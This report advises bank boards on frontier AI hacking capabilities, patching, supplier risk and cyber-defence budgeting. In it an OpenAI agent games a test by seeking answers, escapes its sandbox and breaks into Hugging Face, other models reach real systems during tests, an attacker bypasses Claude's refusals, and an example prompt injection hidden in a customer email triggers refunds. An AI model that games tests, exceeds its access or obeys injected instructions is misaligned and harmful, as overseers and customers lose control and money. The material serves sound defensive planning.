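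Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the trend is real, but neither is a forecast. AISI had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the institute could no longer measure the limits of the newest models' abilities. For a board, the doubling time is mainly a reason to review the threat more than once a year.

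The estimated cost of an attack varies widely by model. Aldasoro and colleagues assume that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. They estimate that this would cost $5,000–10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with rivals such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek.

The AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports much lower costs for runs of the same length on its cyber ranges, at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One likely reason is that AI companies charge much less for text a model has already processed, and a model rereads a lot of text during a long attack.

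These are costs per attempt. If a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten, each success costs more than three times as much. A criminal also has to pay for things that a test does not include, such as hiding the origin of the attack. Even so, the highest estimate would hardly deter a gang that hopes for a large ransom.

Open models, which anyone can download, matter because nobody can recall them or stop users from removing their safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that they trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate came mainly from testing GLM-5.2, an open model released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the ranges.

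On 8 December the AI Security Institute published a newer comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers an open model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users in June. Moonshot released Kimi four months later, in October, and made it downloadable in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the institute's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Boards should therefore plan for criminals to have roughly equivalent capabilities about five months after a developer considers a model too dangerous for general release.

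### What the autumn models can do

The spring results are already out of date. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's summer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its test suites requires models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level, which Irregular calls elite. (Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide.)

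In Irregular's scenarios covering whole attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Epoch AI lists a score of 37% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark in June.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also built ranges with better defences. The table combines the spring figures with results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

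| Simulated network | Defences | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted way in | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Baseline controls, including real-time antivirus | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10, Mythos 5 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; none by GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 |

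In one summer, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt at Zero Energy to succeeding in every finished run. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one should match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. The lag could change. In July the institute declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, and by autumn Kimi had made the same jump.

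### What the tests leave out

The spring ranges had no active defenders, so a model could make any number of detectable mistakes without penalty. In a real bank, an analyst might disconnect a machine after the first alarm. The networks also had far fewer machines, users and files than a real company's, and the model started with access to the network. From the April results, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it was inside. Crisanto and colleagues also caution that the results do not prove that a model can break into a well-defended system.

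The spring tests' omission of detection is serious because speed matters so much in real attacks. In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited by Crisanto and colleagues. A security team that reviewed its alerts every morning would usually be too late. Responding within ten minutes might stop many of the attacks that succeed on a range, but the spring tests provide no evidence on whether it would.

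Other features of the tests make the danger look smaller than it is. AISI limited how many tokens a model could use, and on the ranges the best models were still improving when they reached the limit. A well-funded attacker can pay for more tokens. The test networks are also small, so they contain fewer mistakes to exploit but are easier to search.

### A step change, or old methods used faster?

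Those who see a step change rely mainly on tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). KBY Technologies reported that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC wrote of "a significant step up in cyber capability". AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen before on its ranges.

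Others, relying mainly on evidence from incidents, think AI mostly lets attackers use familiar methods faster against firms with weak basic security. In one incident between December 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took data on up to 195 million people. Crisanto and colleagues describe how two ordinary commercial products, Claude Code and GPT-4.1, did much of the technical work. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. Standard measures such as patching and changing passwords could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved.

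Over the summer, newer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In November, Richard Horne of the NCSC said the risk had risen because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", Martin reported. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly describes AI as highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

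Tests measure what the best models can do, while incident reports show what attackers have needed to do so far, so the two can differ without either being wrong. An intruder who can get in with an old password has no reason to pay for a new exploit, so incident reports will understate what models can do as long as many firms neglect basic security.

Either view would lead a board to fix the basics first, but they differ on how safe the firm will be afterwards. If attackers keep to old methods, a firm with prompt patching and strong login controls can expect most of them to move on to easier targets. If the abilities seen on Zero Energy spread to criminals, some intruders will get into even that firm, through flaws nobody knew about. The firm would then need to notice them quickly, confine them to a small part of the network and restore its systems. Kimi caught up with Mythos 5 quickly, which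 suggests boards should prepare for this now.

### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Some critics accuse Anthropic of amplifying fear to draw attention to its products. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count showing that the company used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, compared with 30 for OpenAI. The count is weak evidence, because a company may talk about danger for commercial reasons and still be right about it.

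Epoch AI's review contains better evidence for the sceptics. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in curl, heavily checked software that many other programs use, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools.

Serious flaws recorded at 21 other notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of usage at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

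Later events mostly support the developers' claims about what their models can do. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was taking a test based on ExploitGym. It looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and then got into Hugging Face using stolen login details and further flaws. Crisanto and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. They add that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and given the agent a lot of computing power, so the incident does not show what a member of the public could do with its products.

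The sceptics were more accurate about timing. GPT-5.5 matched much of what Mythos Preview could do, and OpenAI released it to the public in April, but no cyber catastrophe followed. AI-assisted attacks did rise in the autumn, but Martin reported that the NCSC judged the attackers' tools gave them "no new capability".

Directors can reasonably discount a developer's warnings until an outside tester confirms them. AISI does not sell models, and its results have repeatedly supported developers' main claim, that the leading models can carry out long attacks on their own. The institute has raised its forecasts several times this year.

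### Reading one headline

Constantin (2026) reported the Zero Energy result for The Next Web under the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A director who saw only the headline might conclude that OpenAI's latest model could break into the bank within hours.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended security practices. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. The fastest run, which is the source of the five hours in the headline, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI did not time human attackers on this network, so the contrast some reports drew between the five hours and the five months of building doesn't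 show how the model compares with them.

The conditions favoured the model in several ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- The institute tested a version from before the public release, with its cyber safeguards switched off.
- The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching it.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
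- A mistake in the setup gave the model more access at the start than the testers intended. It had no passwords, but it began much like an intruder who already has a foothold.

The institute nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than they did here. The model also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

The result does not show that someone with an ordinary subscription could do the same to a well-defended firm. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and vets people who want fuller access for security work. But those safeguards protect the firm only until an open model becomes as capable. The result also does not show how often the model would break in from outside, because of the mistake in the setup.

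The institute's test does show that sound configuration and automated controls may not stop a capable model once it has a foothold. The firm then depends on its security team, which the institute did not test. A team on duty round the clock would have had about 15 hours to notice the median run, although the intruder might have done serious damage well before the end. The fastest run could start at midnight and finish before breakfast, so a team that works office hours could miss it entirely. Directors could ask management how long an intruder who got in at midnight would go unnoticed, and when the firm last tested this.

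## How can directors judge their own firm's exposure?

The same AI model poses very different risks to two banks if one fixes flaws in its internet-facing systems within days and the other has lost track of which systems it runs. Directors can do little about attackers' abilities, but they can find out how many weaknesses their own firm has, how long each goes unfixed and what an intruder could reach through it.

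### What the firm runs and what outsiders can reach

Suppose a software maker announces a critical flaw in a file-transfer program that thousands of companies use. A bank must first find out whether it uses the program, which may take minutes with an accurate list of its systems and weeks without one. Buch wanted banks' lists to include third-party software and open-source components (free code that anyone may reuse). A bank that never bought the file-transfer program may still have a copy inside another product.

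Gaps in the list also distort the patching reports the board receives. These reports omit overdue patches on unlisted machines, so a bank with an incomplete list can report better figures than a bank with a complete one.

An accurate list matters more as the number of known flaws grows. Aldasoro and colleagues counted critical flaws, meaning publicly catalogued ones (CVEs) that score 9 or more out of 10 for severity. The count rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and mid-May 2026. They caution that the counts also reflect a larger software industry and more people looking for flaws.

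Counts of new flaws of all severities kept rising over the summer. Google's researchers counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). By mid-November the year's total was about 100,000, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Most of these flaws are in software that a given bank does not use, and attackers ignore most of the rest. The security company VulnCheck, cited by KIberblick, found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

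If the bank does run the program, the next question is whether outsiders can reach it. Anyone can try to exploit a flaw in a public website or a remote-access gateway, but an attacker usually has to get into the network before using a flaw in an internal accounting server. Buch therefore suggested repairing equipment at the edge of the network before cloud and internal systems. Attackers seem to prioritize this equipment too. According to CrowdStrike (2026), 40% of the flaws that China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in internet-facing edge devices.

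Internal systems still need attention, because some attackers log in with a stolen password and some threats come from staff. How far an intruder can get depends on how the bank has divided its network. Criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine they broke into, but the fastest case CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion the attackers began stealing data within four minutes. Barriers between parts of the network, such as separate logins for the payment system, keep working while the security team is still reading the first alert.

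### How fast firms repair known flaws

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its data run from October 2024 to November 2025, before the announcement of Mythos. Exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 31%, while stolen or misused passwords accounted for 13%. These shares exclude breaches caused by staff errors or misuse and those where the entry route is unknown.

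In finance and insurance, exploited flaws accounted for only 22% of breaches and phishing (deceptive messages that trick staff) for 20%. Verizon warns that differences between industries may partly reflect reporting rules. A bank's board should still start from the 22% figure, and not conclude from the higher headline figure that patching has made training against phishing less important. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, attributed 38% of the incidents it handled in the first quarter of 2026 to exploited flaws, but its clients are not a representative sample.

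Verizon also measured how well organisations fixed the most urgent flaws, using the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) public list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days.

IT departments may still have worked as hard as before. Across the more than 13,000 organisations that Verizon studied, the median number of listed flaws each had to patch rose from 11 to 16, CyberScoop and Verizon report. Fixing 38% of 11 flaws or 26% of 16 means fixing about four, so a typical organisation may have fixed as many as before while more were left unpatched. If so, telling staff to try harder would achieve little.

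*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of flaws, counted separately on each machine, were still open four weeks after CISA listed them, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% had no prospect of repair in the near term. The counts come from Abbasi's employer, Qualys, which sells patching tools and supplied Verizon with data.

Yet Abbasi puts the median time from detection to repair at nine days, compared with Verizon's 43. This is probably because Abbasi measures the time to fix each machine, while Verizon measures the time until an organisation has fixed every copy of the flaw. A manager could truthfully give a board either number, but the longer one is usually the better guide to exposure because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

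Directors can use the rules for American federal agencies as an outside benchmark. CISA (2026) ordered the agencies in June 2026 to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and let them defer lower-risk ones. According to CyberScoop, agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four of CISA's risk criteria within three days and check whether an intruder has already used it. The order does not bind banks, and the three-day target is demanding and has no long record, since agencies had 180 days to prepare for the new deadlines. But a bank that allows 30 days for the same kind of flaw should be able to explain why.

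### Old systems and minor flaws

Some systems never get a patch because their makers no longer support them. Large banks often keep such systems because many newer systems depend on them and replacing them is expensive and risky. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) adds that the designers of these older systems often did not have security in mind, which makes the systems hard to improve.

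Flaws in an unsupported system accumulate. If researchers or attackers find one new flaw in it each month, the system has 12 open flaws after a year and 36 after three, however efficient the bank's patching team is. A long record without incidents is weak evidence that a system is secure. Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Unlike an unsupported system, OpenBSD still has developers who can write a patch.

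Buch asked banks to replace or update such systems or, where they cannot, to add controls around them. For example, a bank might cut an old ledger system off from the internet and let only two other machines connect to it. That gives attackers fewer ways in, but the flaws remain, so the board is accepting a risk that grows until the bank replaces the system.

Minor flaws need a different kind of attention because their scores rate each one separately. A bank might have three such flaws: a public web page that reveals staff usernames, an old login page that allows unlimited password guesses, and an internal server that accepts every request from inside the network. Each might go to the bottom of the repair list, even though together they let an outsider find a username, guess the password and send commands to the server.

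Banks normally rank flaws by severity, likelihood of exploitation and impact, and fix the lowest-ranked last. The ESRB expects a surge in critical flaws to delay fixes for minor ones, while frontier models make it easier to combine those minor flaws in an attack. That would make deferral riskier, but no organisation can fix everything at once, and CISA's order directs agencies to defer lower-risk flaws. A bank can reduce the danger by checking whether the flaws it defers could help an attacker reach an important system. A low-scoring flaw one step from the payment system may need a patch before a high-scoring one on an isolated test machine.

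### A worked example

The average number of unrepaired flaws in a firm's software equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time each takes to repair, a rule operations researchers call Little's law. Suppose a bank's software has 120 new critical flaws a month, about a fifth of all those published at the spring rate, and the bank takes 30 days to repair each one. Four flaws arrive per day, so about 120 are unrepaired at any time.

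Suppose also that attackers have a 0.001% chance, or one in 100,000, of exploiting each open flaw at this bank on any given day. With 120 open flaws on each of 365 days, they have 43,800 opportunities a year. The probability that they fail every time is 0.99999 to the power of 43,800, or about 65%, so the probability of at least one exploitation during the year is about 35%.

| Situation | New flaws per month | Days open | Flaws open at once | Daily chance per flaw | Chance of at least one exploitation in a year |
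|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 30 | 120 | 0.001% | 35% |
| AI triples the daily chance | 120 | 30 | 120 | 0.003% | 73% |
| The bank repairs faster | 120 | 10 | 40 | 0.003% | 35% |
| The number of flaws also doubles | 240 | 10 | 80 | 0.003% | 58% |

If AI triples the daily chance, the bank can return to its original risk by cutting the repair time to a third, from 30 days to ten. If the number of new flaws then doubles, the bank would have to cut the repair time again, to five days. A board that approves a repair limit should therefore ask how many flaws the limit assumes. The rise in new flaws may not last. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists a November report that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that it had peaked.

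The example uses an average repair time of ten days, but banks often report the median. Suppose the bank repairs 91% of its flaws in ten days and leaves the other 9%, the share in Abbasi's data with no early prospect of repair, open for a year. Its median is still ten days, but its average is about 42. Once the backlog has built up, the bank has about 168 flaws open at once, more than when it took 30 days to repair each one. With the tripled daily chance, the yearly risk is about 84%. This bank would gain far more from clearing its oldest flaws than from speeding up its already quick repairs.

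### How far to trust the numbers

The daily chance of one in 100,000 is a guess. Over 30 days, it gives attackers a 0.03% chance of exploiting a particular flaw at this bank. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws somewhere in the world, the example assumes that they exploit about one in 50 of those flaws at this bank before it repairs them. The true daily chance could easily be ten times lower. The yearly risk would then start at about 4% and rise to 12% if the daily chance tripled, so the percentages are not forecasts. The comparison between repair times is more reliable, because cutting the repair time from 30 days to ten would still cancel out the tripling.

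The tripling is also hypothetical. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 1.7 times as many per month, while the number of published flaws roughly doubled. Through August, AI seems to have added to firms' risk mainly by increasing the number of flaws, and the chance that attackers would exploit any given flaw had not clearly risen. These figures stop before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November. (VulnCheck must define exploitation more broadly than Google, since 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400.)

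The calculation wrongly treats every day as equally dangerous. A patch shows attackers which part of the program its maker changed, and the ESRB notes that AI models can use that change to find the flaw and build an exploit in less than a day. Danger may therefore peak soon after a patch appears. If so, cutting the repair time from 30 days to ten would help less than the table suggests, because it removes the later, safer days. Cutting it from ten days to two might help more. For some critical systems, the bank may not be able to test and install a patch before an exploit exists, and would then have to shield or disconnect the system until the patch is installed.

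Patching can't stop attackers who exploit a flaw before it is public. CrowdStrike puts the share of such cases at 42%, presumably of all the flaws that attackers exploited. Google's researchers attributed the increase in 2026 mostly to fast attacks on flaws that already had patches. These findings can both be true, because CrowdStrike's figure is a share from 2025, while Google was explaining the increase in 2026.

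The example also assumes that flaws are exploited independently. But a criminal group that has built one good exploit may use it on hundreds of firms in a weekend, and an intruder who gets in through one flaw can then use others. For the same average number of exploitations, this clustering makes quiet years more common and bad years worse. A board that looks only at the chance of at least one exploitation would overlook the risk of several important systems failing together.

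Finally, the table leaves out the harm that patches can do. In one week of November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages or other faults. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. American officials later blamed the push to fix vulnerabilities (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

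The research chief of Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, was less sure, and saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). One bad week is weak evidence for a trend. But a faulty update can do great damage. The ESRB cites an estimate that the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

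The bank in the example installs 1,440 critical patches a year. Suppose careful testing keeps the chance of a serious outage to one in 10,000 per patch, and hurried testing raises it to one in 2,000. The chance of at least one serious outage in a year would then rise from 13% to 51%. These odds are invented too, but they show how a bank could halve its risk of exploitation and lose much of the benefit to outages. Faster patching may still be worthwhile, because staff can usually reverse a bad patch within hours but cannot undo a data theft. The Institute of International Finance, an industry association that Crisanto and colleagues cite, argues that firms should accept more planned downtime as a sign of responsible security.

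### Suppliers that many firms share

A bank can patch only the software it controls. If an outside company runs its payroll or card processing, that company decides when to install the patch. A bank that runs a supplier's product itself has to wait for the supplier to release a fix. If the supplier takes 20 days and the bank then takes ten to install the fix, customers are exposed for 30 days, even though the bank's own report shows ten. Buch reminded banks that they stay fully accountable for outsourced technology and suggested that their contracts require faster repairs.

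Third parties played a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, a share that had grown by 60% in a year. The share was 34% in finance and insurance. Third parties' basic security was often poor. Only 23% of them had fully corrected missing or weak multifactor authentication (a second check, such as a code on a phone) on their cloud accounts. They took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems found with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions.

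Sharing a supplier also links firms that have nothing else in common. If forty banks use the same cloud company, one flaw in its systems can disrupt all forty at once. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm which finds and reports a flaw in shared code bears the cost, while everyone who uses the code benefits. Firms may therefore search for flaws less than they should, which is a reason to search together.

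DORA requires most financial firms in the EU to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB warns that the registers may not capture suppliers' own suppliers or the open-source components they rely on. For example, a bank might pay two card processors so that one can take over if the other fails, without knowing that both rent computers in the same data centre and could fail together. Directors can discover such dependence by picking one critical service and asking which companies' failure would stop it, including companies with which their firm has no contract.

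### Dependence on a few AI companies

Firms are now adding AI companies to these chains. APRA found that some of the large institutions it reviewed depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI. Few had tested how they would leave a critical AI provider or replace it. Contracts often included little on audits, notice of incidents or changes to the model. Some firms had no direct relationship with the AI company because the model came inside software they had bought for another purpose.

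An AI company can fail its customers without suffering an attack. It can withdraw a model, change how it behaves in an update or raise prices. It can also lose permission to serve a country, as happened with Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Crisanto and colleagues call this "sovereign access" risk. It is a particular problem in the EU, because all but one of the leading AI companies its financial sector uses are headquartered elsewhere, according to the ESRB.

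A second AI supplier doesn't protect a firm from problems that affect both suppliers. A German bank that uses Anthropic's model with OpenAI's as a backup is protected if one company has an outage, but an American export ban could cut off both. A model that the bank runs on its own computers would still work under a ban, though it would probably be some months behind the best models. The bank also needs to test the backup in advance because instructions and safety checks written for one model may not work with another. Where AI supports a critical operation, APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, expects a credible fallback, which may be enough trained people to do the work by hand for a week.

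### Risks from the firm's own AI

Employees create one of these risks by giving outside AI services information that should stay inside the firm. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices in 2025, up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes this as use of unapproved tools, but the report itself also counts approved use. More worryingly, 67% of users reached AI services through accounts that did not belong to their employer, so the employer may have no record of what they typed. Source code was the most common material in the data policy violations Verizon examined. If an attacker obtains a bank's code this way, they can use an AI model to search it for flaws.

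APRA found that many firms relied on written policies or checks after the event, and had no technical block on unapproved tools. A block on its own may lead staff to use their own phones instead, so firms usually also need to offer an approved tool that is good enough for the job.

AI that writes software creates a second risk. APRA observed that the volume and speed of AI-assisted programming strained the controls firms use to check changes before release. A bank that ships more code without more checking adds new flaws to its own software, and no outside vendor will patch them.

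AI agents also add to a firm's exposure because they plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases or payment software. During testing, agents have entered real outside systems. An attacker may also use a firm's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 attackers had put malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to produce commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

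How much harm an agent can do depends mainly on its permissions. APRA noted that firms had not yet adapted their login and access systems for non-human users. A bank knows which employees can approve payments and removes that right when they change jobs, but it may not know which of its agents can approve payments or who is responsible for those agents. Crisanto and colleagues list additional controls for agents: an inventory, an activity log, limits on tools and data, human approval for high-impact actions, and a reliable way to stop the agent.

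A bank might use an AI agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds. A fraudster could send a complaint containing a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund £5,000. Training staff to spot suspicious messages would not help, because no employee reads this one. Requiring a person to approve any refund above £50 would stop the payment, but the fraudster could then send a thousand emails asking for £49 each. The bank therefore also needs a daily limit on the agent's total refunds, set in software that the agent cannot change.

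## How should a board decide how much to spend on cyber defence?

In 2026 the ECB and the British authorities asked boards to check whether their firms spent enough on cyber defence, but neither named an amount. The best-known economic model of the question dates from 2002. It shows which estimates the answer depends on and how much an error in one of them matters, but it cannot produce a bank's budget.

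### What supervisors ask boards to review

In May, Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, spoke of banks' "need of additional cybersecurity investment", teiss reported. Buch's letter went to 110 institutions in July, according to The Star's *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans*. Buch wanted management bodies to assess their budgets, staff, tools and "change capacity", roughly the number of changes a bank can safely test and install in a given period. These resources have to support faster patching, newer infrastructure, resilience tests, AI-enabled defence and cooperation with other firms.

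A board can raise a budget in one meeting, but the bank may then need a year to hire and train the engineers. To free up time for banks' existing engineers, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections and less urgent repairs. A board can also free up their time by deciding which of the bank's own projects will wait. Buch also said banks must start preparing now for quantum computers, which threaten today's encryption, and that work needs the same specialists.

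A board should discuss risk appetite measures alongside the budget, because tighter limits cost money to meet. If it cuts the time limit for applying critical patches from 30 days to 10 without funding more testing, the bank will probably miss the new limit. Under DORA, the management body sets both the resilience budget and the tolerance for ICT risk, so it can decide them together.

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wanted investment decisions to reflect the emerging threat and told firms to consider their insurance. They expected firms that had underinvested in basic security to become "progressively more exposed". A budget held at last year's level may therefore buy less protection.

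### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should add to its existing security spending to protect a given set of information. Their model uses four quantities:

- v is the chance that an attack succeeds against the present defences
- L is the chance that someone attacks during the period, multiplied by the damage a successful attack would do
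- z is the extra money the firm spends
- S(z,v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z

Without extra spending, the firm's expected loss is vL. Spending z reduces it to S(z,v) × L, so the net benefit is (v − S(z,v))L − z. The firm should choose the z that maximises this benefit, so it should stop when another euro of spending would reduce the expected loss by only one euro.

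Suppose a bank puts the chance of a serious attack next year at 50% and the damage from a successful one at €400 million, so L is €200 million. Its present defences would fail against one attack in ten, so v is 0.1 and the expected loss is €20 million. Assume S = v/(1 + az), one of the forms that Gordon and Loeb studied, where a measures how effectively spending reduces the risk. If a is 1 when z is in millions of euros, the first million halves the expected loss and saves €10 million. The second million saves €3.3 million, the third €1.7 million, the fourth exactly €1 million and the fifth only €0.7 million.

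The exact optimum is z = (√(avL) − 1)/a, which gives €3.5 million. The table shows how the answer changes with the bank's estimates.

| Chance that an attack succeeds now (v) | Effectiveness of spending (a) | Optimal extra spending | Chance of success afterwards | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | €3.5 million | 2.2% | €4.5 million |
| 30% | 1 | €6.7 million | 3.9% | €7.7 million |
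| 30% | 0.5 | €9.0 million | 5.5% | €11.0 million |
| 30% | 0.067 | €15.0 million | 15% | €30.0 million |
| 30% | 0.017 or less | Nothing | 30% | €60.0 million |

If frontier AI triples the bank's vulnerability, optimal spending does not quite double. The formula contains a square root because each extra million reduces risk by less than the one before. A manager who asks for triple the budget because the threat has tripled is therefore making an assumption about how effective the spending will be, and directors can ask what that assumption is.

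AI may also make existing tools less effective, for example because attackers move before the tools raise an alarm. At first this justifies more spending, because the bank needs more money for the same protection and still has a lot to lose. Optimal spending peaks at €15 million, when a has fallen to about 0.067, and then declines. It reaches zero when a is one-sixtieth (about 0.017), because the first €1 million would then cut the chance of a successful attack only from 30% to 29.5%, reducing expected losses by slightly less than €1 million.

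A result of zero means that this particular measure is a poor purchase, but a bank still cannot leave its payment system undefended, because its legal duties apply. Another measure with a higher value of a, such as disconnecting the system from the internet, may be well worth funding.

### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of S, optimal spending never exceeds vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 37% of the expected loss. For the form of S used in the table, the ceiling is 25%, which the bank reaches only in the row with €15 million.

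The rule applies to the expected loss, which is easy to confuse with the damage. In the first row the expected loss is €20 million, so the ceiling is €7.4 million. Applying the rule to the €400 million damage would give €147 million. The rule also covers only new spending. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) likewise defines z, the investment, as money beyond the existing baseline. A bank that already spends €50 million a year cannot use the rule to check whether that amount is right.

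The rule holds for many other versions of S, but not for all. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the justified share can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

The difference comes from how quickly the returns fall. In the bank example, the first million achieves most of the reduction in risk, and no amount of money removes the risk completely. Suppose instead that a bank has an expected loss of €20 million, spread equally across 100 exposed servers. Disconnecting a server costs €190,000 and prevents €200,000 of expected loss. The bank should disconnect all of them, at a cost of €19 million, or 95% of the expected loss. The 37% rule does not apply here because the return is the same for every server, so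 it is not a reason to reject the plan.

More vulnerable systems do not always justify more spending. Gordon and Loeb found that, for their second family of functions, optimal spending rises with vulnerability and then falls, because very exposed information becomes too expensive to protect. In one of their examples, the firm should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. An old banking system may be in a similar position if each extra control barely reduces its exposure, in which case the bank would do better to replace it.

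### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb treated the chance of an attack as fixed. Real attackers choose targets and can spend more when defences improve. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. It finds that the original model underestimates what the defender needs to spend over broad ranges of vulnerability, and that a rational defender may spend as much as the whole potential loss. It also finds that optimal spending can jump from "all in" to nothing. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) likewise concludes that an attacker's investment makes the defender's less effective and raises optimal defence spending.

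Deterrence helps to explain the jumps. A modest improvement in defences may not change an attacker's plans, but a larger one sends the attacker to another target. Deterrence becomes harder to achieve as attacks become cheaper. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 in the British government's test. At that price, a gang hoping for a $1 million ransom would break even if about one attempt in 6,000 succeeded. The gang has other costs, such as laundering the money, but few banks can expect to deter attackers by making each attempt slightly less likely to work.

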